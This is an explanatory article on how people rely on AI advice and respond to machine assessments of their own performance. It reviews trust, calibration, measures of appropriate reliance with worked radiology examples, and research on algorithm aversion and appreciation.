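# Human reliance on AI advice and machine assessments of the user's own performance

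## What are reliance on AI and machine assessment of the user?

Reliance on AI means acting on advice from an AI system, such as a suggested diagnosis, a sales forecast or a chatbot's answer to a legal question. Psychologists, computer scientists and engineers study it because people often give such advice too much or too little weight. AI systems also increasingly evaluate their users' performance. These evaluations, called machine assessments, may change people's confidence in their own ability, and so how readily they follow the system's advice the next time.

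A clinician can receive both AI advice and a machine assessment of her own work in a single visit. Suppose she examines a child with a fever and a cough, and her software suggests a viral infection based on her notes. She then prescribes an antibiotic, and the software displays a red warning that the drug is unnecessary. The suggested diagnosis is advice about the child, while the warning is an assessment of the clinician's decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool in Nairobi clinics that raises such warnings while the patient is still there. In one of the paper's examples, a clinician removed an unneeded antibiotic after seeing a warning.

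### Reliance and trust

The basic vocabulary for reliance on AI advice comes from earlier research on automation in aircraft, ships and factories, where an operator has to decide whether to leave a machine running or take over. Parasuraman and Riley set out four terms in 1997. Use means voluntarily turning the automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, which leads operators to monitor it poorly or biases their decisions. Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on human performance, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

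False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley argue that they arise because designers often forget how rare the dangerous condition is. In a hypothetical example, a fault occurs on 10 flights in 10,000, and an alarm catches nearly all of these faults and sounds wrongly on only 1% of the other flights. That still produces about 100 false alarms and 10 true ones. A pilot who learns to ignore the alarm is therefore right about ten times out of eleven, but the other time may end in disaster.

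Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, begin with cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See explain such cases mainly through trust, which they define as an attitude, whereas reliance is a behaviour. To trust an agent, human or machine, is to expect that it will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes an intention to rely on the machine, but the person can act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a system but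 have no time to engage it.

People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed recent experiments on AI advice and argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. A questionnaire in which the clinician rates the software as trustworthy is therefore poor evidence of what she does when the software disagrees with her. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as a behavior, regardless of what people feel.

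Lee and See wanted operators' trust to match a system's capability, not simply to increase. They described several ways it can fail to match. A person may trust the system too much or too little overall. Trust may also vary too little with capability, so that a very good system and a mediocre one get nearly the same trust. It may also be too general, as when a radiologist who trusts a program because it detects fractures well also trusts its findings on tumours, where it is much worse.

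Advice from AI makes this last demand harder to meet because the person makes a new decision in each case. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review that applies research on human advisers to AI, covers only systems that give a person input and leave the decision to them. It excludes systems that act unless a human overrides them. The same distinction separates most research on AI advice from older work on autopilots.

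### Self-confidence, calibration and complementary performance

Whether a person follows advice depends partly on their self-confidence, which here means how likely they think their own answer is to be right, rather than a bold or timid character. The timing of the question matters, because only a rating taken before the advice appears is clearly about the person's own judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice in pathology, reports that people with higher confidence at baseline relied slightly less on the AI, although this result was only borderline statistically significant. Higher confidence during the AI-assisted assessments was associated with more reliance, but this is hard to interpret because confidence may make people rely on the advice, or agreement with the AI may make them confident.

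Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A clinician is well calibrated if, among all the diagnoses that she holds with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. If only half of them are, she is overconfident. The idea applies equally to the confidence figures that many AI systems display and to people's beliefs about those figures. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its displayed confidence alone. From the participants' answers they estimated that people began by assuming the AI was right about 65% of the time when it displayed 50%. Fifty rounds with immediate feedback corrected much of the error: among participants whose AI displayed inflated confidence, the share of wrong AI answers that they accepted as right fell from 62% to 19%. A clinician rarely gets feedback so fast. (Lee and See use "calibration" for something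 else, the match between trust and a machine's capability, and both uses are common.)

People and machines make different mistakes, so a person with AI might do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementary performance. Suppose a clinician and an AI each diagnose the same 100 patients, and she is right on 70 and the AI on 80. Both are right on 60 patients, she alone on 10, the AI alone on 20, and neither on the last 10. If she always follows the AI, she gets 80 right, no better than the AI alone, but she would get 90 if she always knew which of the two to believe.

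Real people score between these figures or below them. If she keeps her own diagnosis on 6 of the 10 patients where she alone is right, and adopts the AI's on 18 of the 20 where the AI alone is right, she gets 60 + 6 + 18 = 84, which is complementary performance. She over-relied on the AI for 4 patients and under-relied on it for 2. General trust in the AI could have raised her score to at most 80, so her gain over the AI came entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell the cases where the AI is more likely to be right from those where she is.

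Definitions of over-reliance differ on the 10 patients whom both the person and the AI got wrong. Raees and Papangelis count any acceptance of incorrect advice as over-reliance. A stricter definition counts it only if the person's own judgement would have been better, so accepting the advice for these 10 patients would not qualify.

### The three-step experiment

In most laboratory studies of AI advice, the participant first answers a question alone and often rates their confidence. They then see the AI's answer, sometimes with a confidence figure or an explanation, and give a second answer, which may be the same as the first.

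Psychologists developed the procedure in the 1990s to study human advisers. They called it the judge-advisor system, where the "judge" is the person who has to decide. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviews the early work, and *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 later studies published up to 2020. AI researchers kept the procedure but replaced the human adviser with a machine. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice. Four showed the advice from the start, and some used both formats.

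Recording the clinician's first answer lets a study detect reliance. If her final diagnosis matches the AI's, she may have adopted it, or she may have reached it on her own before seeing the AI's answer. In the example of the 100 patients, she and the AI agree on at least 60 without any reliance. A study that recorded only final answers would count all of those agreements as reliance.

For the same reason, the informative cases are those in which the first answer and the advice differ. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of only such cases, 206 in total from 27 participants. In these cases, a switch to the AI's answer is a direct measure of reliance. Participants who had been more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch. The analysis was possible only because participants gave a first answer, though it was post hoc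 and the sample was small.

When the answers are numbers, comparing a person's first and final answers also shows how far they moved towards the advice. Someone who estimates a distance at 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 440 km has moved 40% of the way. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pooled 129 datasets, found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good quality.

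These experiments measure reliance clearly, but under conditions somewhat unlike ordinary life. Kämmer and colleagues point out that participants in most laboratory studies cannot choose whether to receive advice, and that they decide within minutes, usually for little or no payment. Managers in field studies choose whom to ask, often know their advisers, and may take months to decide. Experiments on AI are also limited, since 20 of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices and 7 used a simulated AI. Writing down a first answer may also affect the final one, by making people think harder or making them reluctant to change their answer. In practice, a clinician in a busy surgery may see the AI's suggestion before forming any view.

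### Machine assessment

A machine assessment is an automated judgment of how good a person's decision, work or conduct is by some standard. The standard makes the assessment normative. Software that records the length of a customer call as nine minutes has made a measurement. If it marks the call as too long, it has made an assessment, because it applies someone's decision about how long calls should be. A normative standard need not be moral or even sensible. Kämmer and colleagues use "normative" for benchmarks such as giving one's own estimate and the adviser's equal weight, which would be a bad rule if the adviser's estimates were poor.

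Advice and assessment overlap. If a question has only two possible answers, telling the user that her answer is wrong also tells her which one to choose, though with twenty possible answers it would only rule one out. Advice can also imply an assessment, as in the three-step experiment, where an AI answer that contradicts the participant's first answer implies that the participant is wrong. But an explicit assessment can cover things that advice about a case does not, such as how often a clinician is right about fevers or how her work compares with her colleagues'.

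Machine assessments differ in the standard they use. Some measure correctness. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines tennis umpires whose in-or-out calls can be overturned on review by Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system. Other assessments compare a person with other people, as when a delivery firm's software ranks a driver in the slowest fifth. Somebody always ranks at the bottom, however well everyone drives. A third kind measures quality, where work can be better or worse without being right or wrong. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (2026) deals with AI feedback on students' work and the students' confidence in their self-assessments.

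Machine assessments of a user's conduct are the hardest to judge. For example, a user may ask a chatbot whether they were right to stop speaking to a brother, and the chatbot may reply that they were. Ibrahim and colleagues note that such choices have no clear benchmark for a correct answer, which makes over-reliance harder to detect.

The timing of an assessment determines what the person can still do about it. Before a decision, a screen might show a clinician that she has been right on 60% of similar cases, which she can consider as she weighs the AI's suggestion. The red flag in Nairobi appears during the visit. The clinics had considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Hawk-Eye review comes after the umpire's call, so the umpire can't call that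 ball differently but may call later ones differently.

The consequences of a machine's assessment range from none to serious. A student can ignore comments on an essay. An umpire whose call Hawk-Eye reverses is corrected in front of a crowd. A call-centre worker may lose a bonus because software gave her calls a low score. Information can change behaviour only if the person believes it or at least wonders whether it is true. Money can change behaviour even without belief, so the worker may start to speak in ways that raise her score while remaining sure that the software is wrong.

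Finally, the system that assesses the user may also be the one that advises her. Hawk-Eye gives the umpire no advice before the call. The Nairobi tool does both jobs, because it displays a reason and an action to consider along with its colour. Combining the roles is convenient, but it can make one opinion look like two. Suppose an AI suggests malaria, the clinician writes typhoid, and the same AI then flags her diagnosis as doubtful based on the same notes. The flag may feel like confirmation that she was wrong, but it adds no evidence about the patient. A verdict based on how her earlier typhoid diagnoses turned out would add evidence that neither she nor the AI had used.

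## How can we tell whether someone relies on AI too much or too little?

People's own ratings of how much they rely on an AI match their behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such ratings had a correlation of 0.425 with how often participants followed the AI's recommendations. Researchers therefore usually measure reliance from people's decisions. To say that someone relied too much or too little, they also need a standard for what the person should have done. Different measures use different standards and can lead to opposite conclusions about the same person.

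### Correct switches and correct refusals

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, take the correct answer as their standard. They look at cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's and one of the two is right. The person then either switches or refuses to switch, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Person switches to the AI's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
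|---|---|---|
| AI right, first answer wrong | Correct switch | Under-reliance |
| AI wrong, first answer right | Over-reliance | Correct refusal |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree. For example, if both are wrong and the person then finds the right answer, the researchers regard this as collaboration with the AI rather than reliance on it.

From the four outcomes they calculate two ratios:

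- Relative AI reliance = correct switches / all cases in which the AI was right and the first answer wrong
- Relative self-reliance = correct refusals / all cases in which the first answer was right and the AI wrong

The clinician in the earlier example of 100 patients made 18 of 20 possible correct switches and 6 of 10 possible correct refusals, so her ratios are 0.9 and 0.6. A perfect score is 1 on both.

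Other researchers have also used the two ratios. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants judged whether reviews were genuine. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) applied the ratios to 46 people who had to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue. Each participant received advice from two versions of an AI, one of which was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers concluded that the skewed data made it harder for participants to rely on the AI appropriately. With three possible diseases, a participant and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and neither ratio counts those cases.

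Reporting two ratios has an advantage over reporting one average because the ratios can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations that included examples made more correct switches than participants who saw explanations based on features of the case (99% confidence interval for the difference, 0.3% to 32.9%). But they made fewer correct refusals than participants who saw no explanation (95% confidence interval for the difference, 1.0% to 24.6%). The comparison groups differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI whether or not it was right.

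Researchers agree less on what to call these outcomes than on how to calculate them. Raees and Papangelis compare several naming schemes, including one in which a correct switch is "beneficial over-reliance". They also distinguish three main views of appropriate reliance in the literature, one of which is represented by Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, and note that there is little research on how valid these views are across domains.

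### Weight of advice

Numerical answers need a different measure, because people often settle somewhere between their own estimate and the advice. The usual one is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it. The earlier example, in which someone moved from 400 km to 440 km after advice of 500 km, gives 40/100, or 0.4. A negative value means the person moved away from the advice. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate and erratic when the two are close. If the advice had been 401 km and the person had settled on 410 km, the weight would have been 10.

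A weight of 0.4 is neither too high nor too low in itself. Statistics offers one yardstick for the simplest case, in which the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. The weight that minimises the average squared error is then

person's error variance / (person's error variance + adviser's error variance)

Someone who is as accurate as their adviser should therefore move halfway toward the advice. If the person's error variance is three times the adviser's, the best weight on the advice is 0.75, so someone who always moves 40% of the way relies too little. This is true even though a smaller move would have given a better answer on the occasions when the advice was bad.

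### Errors that nobody could have foreseen

When people choose between two answers, appropriate reliance is usually defined as accepting the AI's recommendation when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. But people have to choose before they know whether the recommendation is correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this definition lacks a statistical basis and leads to contradictions.

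In a hypothetical example, a radiologist and an AI disagree about whether 100 scans show an abnormality, so one of them is right each time. In 60 of these disagreements (type A, such as possible fractures), the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 40 (type B, such as possible tumours), it is right only 40% of the time. The radiologist can see which type a scan belongs to, but she cannot tell whether the AI is right about that particular scan.

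If she always follows the AI, she gets 54 + 16 = 70 scans right. If she follows it only on type A scans and keeps her own answer on type B, she gets 54 + 24 = 78 right, and nobody with the same information could expect to do better. Yet she still accepts the AI's answer on 6 type A scans where it is wrong and rejects it on 16 type B scans where it is right. Under the usual definition, she over-relied 6 times and under-relied 16 times, so her ratios are 54/70 and 24/30 rather than 1 and 1.

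Guo and colleagues relate their approach to Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's distinction between grading reliance by its outcome and grading it by the strategy behind it. Epistemologists similarly distinguish a true belief from one justified by the evidence a person has. The radiologist's 22 errors were justified by the evidence she had. If a study counts them as poor reliance, its designers may look for a flaw in her judgement that isn't there.

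Guo and colleagues also object that the usual definition counts every error equally. Following the AI on a type B scan is a minor mistake because it lowers the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 40%, an average loss of 0.2 correct answers per scan. Refusing to follow the AI on a type A scan loses an average of 0.8, four times as much.

### Guo and colleagues' framework

An alternative framework treats the final decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own first answer and the AI's. It assumes that the person actually forms her own view and consults the AI. The framework then compares her score with the scores an ideal decision-maker could get from the same two recommendations.

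The **reliance level** is the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that the AI's answer ≠ the person's first answer)

The **rational baseline** is the best score available to someone who must either always follow the AI or never follow it. In the illustration, always following scores 70 and never following scores 30, so the baseline is 70.

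The **rational benchmark** is the expected score of someone who knows, from everything visible in each case, how likely each recommendation is to be right, and who always picks the likelier one. Here it is 78. This ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 60 of the 100 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 60%. Anyone who follows it more often over-relies, and anyone who follows it less often under-relies. The benchmark exceeds the baseline by 8, which is the most that combining the two recommendations can add.

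The **mis-reliant benchmark** is the best score anyone could get at the person's actual reliance level. To reach it, someone would follow the AI in the same number of disagreements as the person did, choosing those where the AI's answer is likely to improve most on the person's.

These quantities split the shortfall into two parts. **Reliance loss**, the rational benchmark minus the mis-reliant benchmark, is the points lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. **Discrimination loss**, the mis-reliant benchmark minus the person's actual score, is the points lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the rational benchmark and the baseline to make results comparable across tasks.

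Suppose three other radiologists, Maria, Paul and Ruth, face the same 100 disagreements. Maria follows the AI in 40 type A cases and 20 type B cases, but within each type she cannot tell when it is right. She gets 44 cases right by following the AI (36 type A and 8 type B) and 14 right by rejecting its advice (2 type A and 12 type B), for a total of 58. Paul follows the AI in all 60 type A cases and 20 type B cases. Ruth follows it in 40 type A cases and no type B cases.

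| | Reliance level | Score | Correct switches | Correct refusals | Reliance loss (cases) | Discrimination loss (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow only in type A | 60% | 78 | 54/70 | 24/30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow | 100% | 70 | 70/70 | 0/30 | 8 | 0 |
| Maria | 60% | 58 | 44/70 | 14/30 | 0 | 20 |
| Paul | 80% | 74 | 62/70 | 12/30 | 4 | 0 |
| Ruth | 40% | 62 | 36/70 | 26/30 | 16 | 0 |

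Maria has exactly the appropriate reliance level but the lowest score in the table. Her loss of 20 is entirely discrimination loss, and it is 2.5 times the 8 cases that combining the two recommendations could have added. Paul over-relies by 20 percentage points and Ruth under-relies by 20, but Ruth loses four times as much because the AI was much better than her in the cases where she refused its advice. Paul has a worse ratio of correct refusals than Maria, although he gets 16 more scans right.

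The older measures conflict on whether Maria relies on the AI too much or too little. She scores below the AI alone, which suggests that she should have followed it more. But she accepted its answer in 16 of the 30 cases where it was wrong (53%) and rejected it in 26 of the 70 where it was right (37%), which suggests that she followed it too readily. Guo and colleagues describe the same contradiction in published research: a team that performs worse than its AI seems to rely on it too little, yet several studies trace most of the loss to people accepting wrong recommendations.

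Someone with no reliance loss may still do better by changing how often they follow the AI. Maria's reliance loss is zero, but she would gain 12 points by following the AI every time. The appropriate level of 60% is best only for someone who follows the AI in the right 60 cases, and a higher level may be better for someone who can't. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trying to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

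They suggest that the two losses may still call for different remedies. Someone who misjudges how often the AI is right overall could be told its accuracy. Discrimination loss is harder to fix because a person may be misjudging either the AI's chance of being right in a given case or her own. If she misjudges her own chance, they suggest giving her information about human performance on the task.

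### Three experiments reanalysed

The illustration gives the probabilities, but in a real experiment researchers have to estimate them. Guo and colleagues do this in two ways. For their main results, they treat the pattern in the experimental data as the true one. When every case is unique, this amounts to assuming that an ideal decision-maker would have known who was right, so it gives an upper limit for the benchmark. It also brings back some of the hindsight they object to and probably inflates discrimination loss. Their second method groups similar cases and gives the ideal decision-maker only each group's average, which yields a lower limit. They report that both methods support the same conclusions. The paper plots the payoffs but doesn't give numbers for the losses, so the results below concern the relative size of the losses.

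In the first experiment, by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Guo and colleagues analysed five conditions in which participants saw the AI's answer, either alone or with information such as a heatmap of important words or the AI's accuracy. In all five, participants scored below the rational baseline, which here was the score of the AI alone. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

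Reliance loss was similar whether participants saw heatmaps or the AI's overall accuracy, but discrimination loss was smaller when they saw the accuracy figure. This is a little surprising, since that figure is the same for every review and cannot show which answers are wrong. Participants may have compared it with how sure they felt about each review.

In the second experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues chose an AI about as accurate as the participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part that used multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One of its four conditions had no explanations, and the other three had different kinds of explanation. In all four, participants did better than either they or the AI would have done alone, and explanations brought no significant improvement. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't helped because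 they led people to over-rely on the AI.

The reanalysis confirms that participants followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have. Their performance was only slightly above the baseline, relative to the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. But Guo and colleagues found that following the AI too often accounted for very little of this shortfall, and that most of it came from discrimination loss. If this is right, persuading participants to trust the AI less would have helped little, and a better explanation would have helped them recognise the questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

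In the third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, while others gave their own prediction first. All gave both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss, which would mean that answering first improved how often people followed the AI but not their choice of when to follow it. This result is less secure than the others because Guo and colleagues describe it the opposite way in an appendix that repeats the analysis with the grouping method, even though they say the two analyses agree. Both groups scored better on their probabilities than on their yes-or-no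 answers.

### The amount and quality of reliance

*On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) also separates how much people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. People in this study see the AI's recommendation from the start and give no first answer, so the amount of reliance is the share of all recommendations that a person accepts.

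In their example, an AI is right on 7 of 10 two-option questions, and a person follows it on 7. If she follows it on the 7 questions where it is right, she gets all 10 correct. If she follows 6 right recommendations and 1 wrong one, she gets 8 correct, and with 5 and 2 she gets 6. At worst, she follows 4 right recommendations and all 3 wrong ones, and gets 4 correct. She relies on the AI equally often in each case, so the scores differ only because of the quality of her reliance, meaning which recommendations she follows.

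Someone who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones has an expected accuracy of

share followed × AI accuracy + (1 − share followed) × (1 − AI accuracy)

With a 70% accurate AI, this accuracy rises steadily from 30% for a person who never follows it to 70% for one who always does, so every 10 percentage points of blind following adds 4 points of accuracy. A new feature can therefore improve people's accuracy in an experiment just by making them follow the AI more often, even if they are no better at judging its advice. By the same formula, Maria's expected score would have been 54 if she had picked her 60 cases at random, so her score of 58 shows a slight ability to tell good advice from bad.

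In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but probably didn't improve participants' ability to tell good advice from bad. Participants rejected wrong advice no more often with explanations (a reported 37.7%) than without them (40.0%), and the difference could easily be chance. Explanations also had about the same effect on how often people followed the AI whether it was right or wrong. The paper itself warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations improved this ability.

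The more accurate an AI is, the less often a person can override it without becoming less accurate than it is. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person who follows the AI less than (2 × AI accuracy − 100%) of the time must be less accurate than the AI. This threshold is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time, and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Someone who overrides the 90% accurate AI on a quarter of all questions will do worse than it, even if she catches all its mistakes.

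Unlike Guo and colleagues, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a person under-relies if she follows the AI less often than it is right, and over-relies if she follows it more often. If the 100 disagreements were the whole task, the radiologist who follows the AI only in type A would be under-relying, because she follows it 60% of the time and it is right 70% of the time. Yet no other policy has a higher expected score. Schoeffer and colleagues' standard suits someone who can recognise every error the AI makes. Guo and colleagues' standard takes into account how well a person could do with the information available.

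### When always following the AI is best

Sometimes the available information doesn't help a person tell when the AI is right. Suppose that the AI is right in 70% of its disagreements with a radiologist about scans, and that neither the type of scan nor anything else she knows makes this more or less likely. On each of these scans, she has a 70% chance of being right if she follows the AI and a 30% chance if she doesn't, so each refusal lowers her expected number of correct answers by 0.4. The appropriate reliance level is therefore 100%. The ideal decision-maker always follows the AI and scores 70, which is also the baseline.

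This result can hold even when the person has some useful knowledge. Suppose the AI were right in 90% of type A cases and 55% of type B cases, and the radiologist knew that it was weaker in type B. It would still be right more often than she is in type B, so she would score 76 by always following it, against 72 by following it only in type A. Schemmer and colleagues likewise accept that when nobody can detect an AI's errors, people should always follow it if it performs better than they do on average, and never if it performs worse. They designed their ratios for tasks where people can detect at least some errors.

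Complementary performance is difficult to use as a standard of good reliance when the benchmark equals the baseline. No one can then expect to beat the AI alone, so a person who fails to do so may have made no mistake. Guo and colleagues' losses also cannot be expressed in their usual form, because that would require dividing by zero. Lai and Tan's experiment came close to this situation.

Complementary performance can also be too easy a standard. Bansal and colleagues' participants met it in every condition but missed most of the possible gain. Whether people meet it depends heavily on the task and AI that researchers choose, as well as on how well people use the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025), a longer version of Schoeffer and colleagues' paper, adds that people who follow an AI too often or too rarely may still improve on its accuracy. A team can therefore beat its AI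 without relying on it appropriately. The distance from the rational benchmark is more informative, if researchers can estimate it well.

### What a score leaves out

Guo and colleagues' framework allows any scoring rule, so the payoff can reflect more than the number of correct answers. For example, researchers could make a missed tumour count for more than a false alarm. But a score for today's decisions leaves out their effect on later ones. A radiologist who always follows an AI that is slightly more accurate than she is has the highest expected score this year, but she may gradually lose the skill to work without it or to notice when it starts to fail. Researchers could in principle include this loss in the payoff, though they would need to know how quickly the skill declines. A second opinion that adds one correct answer in a hundred may also not be worth an hour of the radiologist's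 day, and the score won't reflect this unless the scoring rule accounts for time.

Responsibility is harder to express as a payoff. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in fields such as medicine and criminal justice, experts keep the power to override the AI and bear responsibility for the final decision. A patient may reasonably expect the doctor to have examined the scan, even if always accepting the AI's answer would produce slightly fewer errors. Schemmer and colleagues also see an ethical difference between cases where the AI's advice leads a person to abandon a correct answer and cases where she would have been wrong anyway, although both lower the score by the same amount.

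A score also doesn't reflect why someone followed the advice. Two radiologists may accept the same correct answers, one after checking the scan and the other because the AI's conclusion matched what she hoped to find. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The second radiologist may do as well as the first until the AI uses poor reasoning to reach a conclusion she likes.

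All of these measures except the weight of advice also need an answer or outcome to score against, and personal and moral questions may not have one. If a chatbot advises someone to leave her job, researchers can record whether she changes her mind, but they cannot work out a rational benchmark without first deciding what counts as a good life for her.

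## Do people in fact rely on AI too much or too little?

People do both, and the same person may do both within minutes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria each judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photographs and specifications, and a verdict from GPT-5.1, a large language model. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them, as judged by three car experts. In the group that got only a verdict from the AI, people went against correct advice in 24.2% of all decisions and agreed with wrong advice in 14.1%.

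Most participants probably made both of these errors, rather than some always following the AI and others never following it. Someone who always followed the AI would have been right about 75% of the cars and someone who never did about 25%, so a mixture of the two would have produced widely scattered scores. Across the whole experiment, the scores had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, close to the roughly 12 points that chance alone would produce if everyone had the same 64% probability of judging a car correctly.

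The participants did not answer before seeing the AI's advice, so some of this agreement may have been independent of it. The measures still conflict in the way described earlier. The group was right 61.8% of the time, below the AI's 75%, yet agreed with 56% of the wrong advice.

### Algorithm aversion

Psychologists at first worried mainly about too little reliance. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies and showed that statistical rules did better than human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies found that algorithms outperformed people by about 10% on average. People often preferred a human forecaster anyway. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether one reason is that people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

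In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school admissions officer. They saw information about real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the main task, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. Another group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third group did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, which paid $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

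People who had seen the model's forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues found support for this in four more studies, each with 206 to 1,036 participants. In one of them, participants chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's, so attachment to one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation.

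This is an unusually clear case of under-reliance. The choice covered all ten forecasts, so a participant could not follow the model on some students and ignore it on others. Since the model was more accurate than people in every study, anyone who turned it down could expect to earn less. Dietvorst and colleagues argue that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow route to work will probably think little of it, but may stop using a satnav that picks a slow route.

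The same three researchers later reported a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018): people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported six experiments that seem to show the opposite. Most of them used the three-step procedure with numerical estimates. Some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, but the number itself was the same. In the first three experiments both descriptions were true, because the "algorithm" simply averaged other people's estimates. Participants gave more weight to the advice when they thought it was an algorithm's:

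| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight of "human" advice | Weight of "algorithm" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Songs' positions in the music charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, with a new sample | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a professional society for the study of decision-making, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected participants to give the human advice 14 percentage points more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight.

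"Appreciation" here means that people gave an algorithm more weight than they gave other people, not that they gave it enough. In an additional experiment with 671 people, some participants received an estimate that an algorithm had derived from 314 people's answers, while others received the estimate of one person picked at random. Participants moved their own estimates 34% of the way towards the algorithm's and 24% of the way towards the person's. Logg and colleagues put the ideal weights at 100% and 50%. By this standard, participants relied too little on both advisers, especially the algorithm.

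Under-reliance was worse among people with relevant experience. Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their job. Both groups predicted events such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the EU by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made their forecasts less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

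### Why the two sets of results differ

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes either preferred it or were indifferent, and seeing the mistakes turned people against it.

Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues took one of the tasks from *Algorithm Aversion*, in which participants rank US states by number of airline passengers, and gave it to 403 people without feedback. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. Some of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be confidence in one's own judgment, which many people overestimate. It is unclear why participants in *Algorithm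 Aversion* who did the same task without feedback were indifferent between the algorithm and their own estimates.

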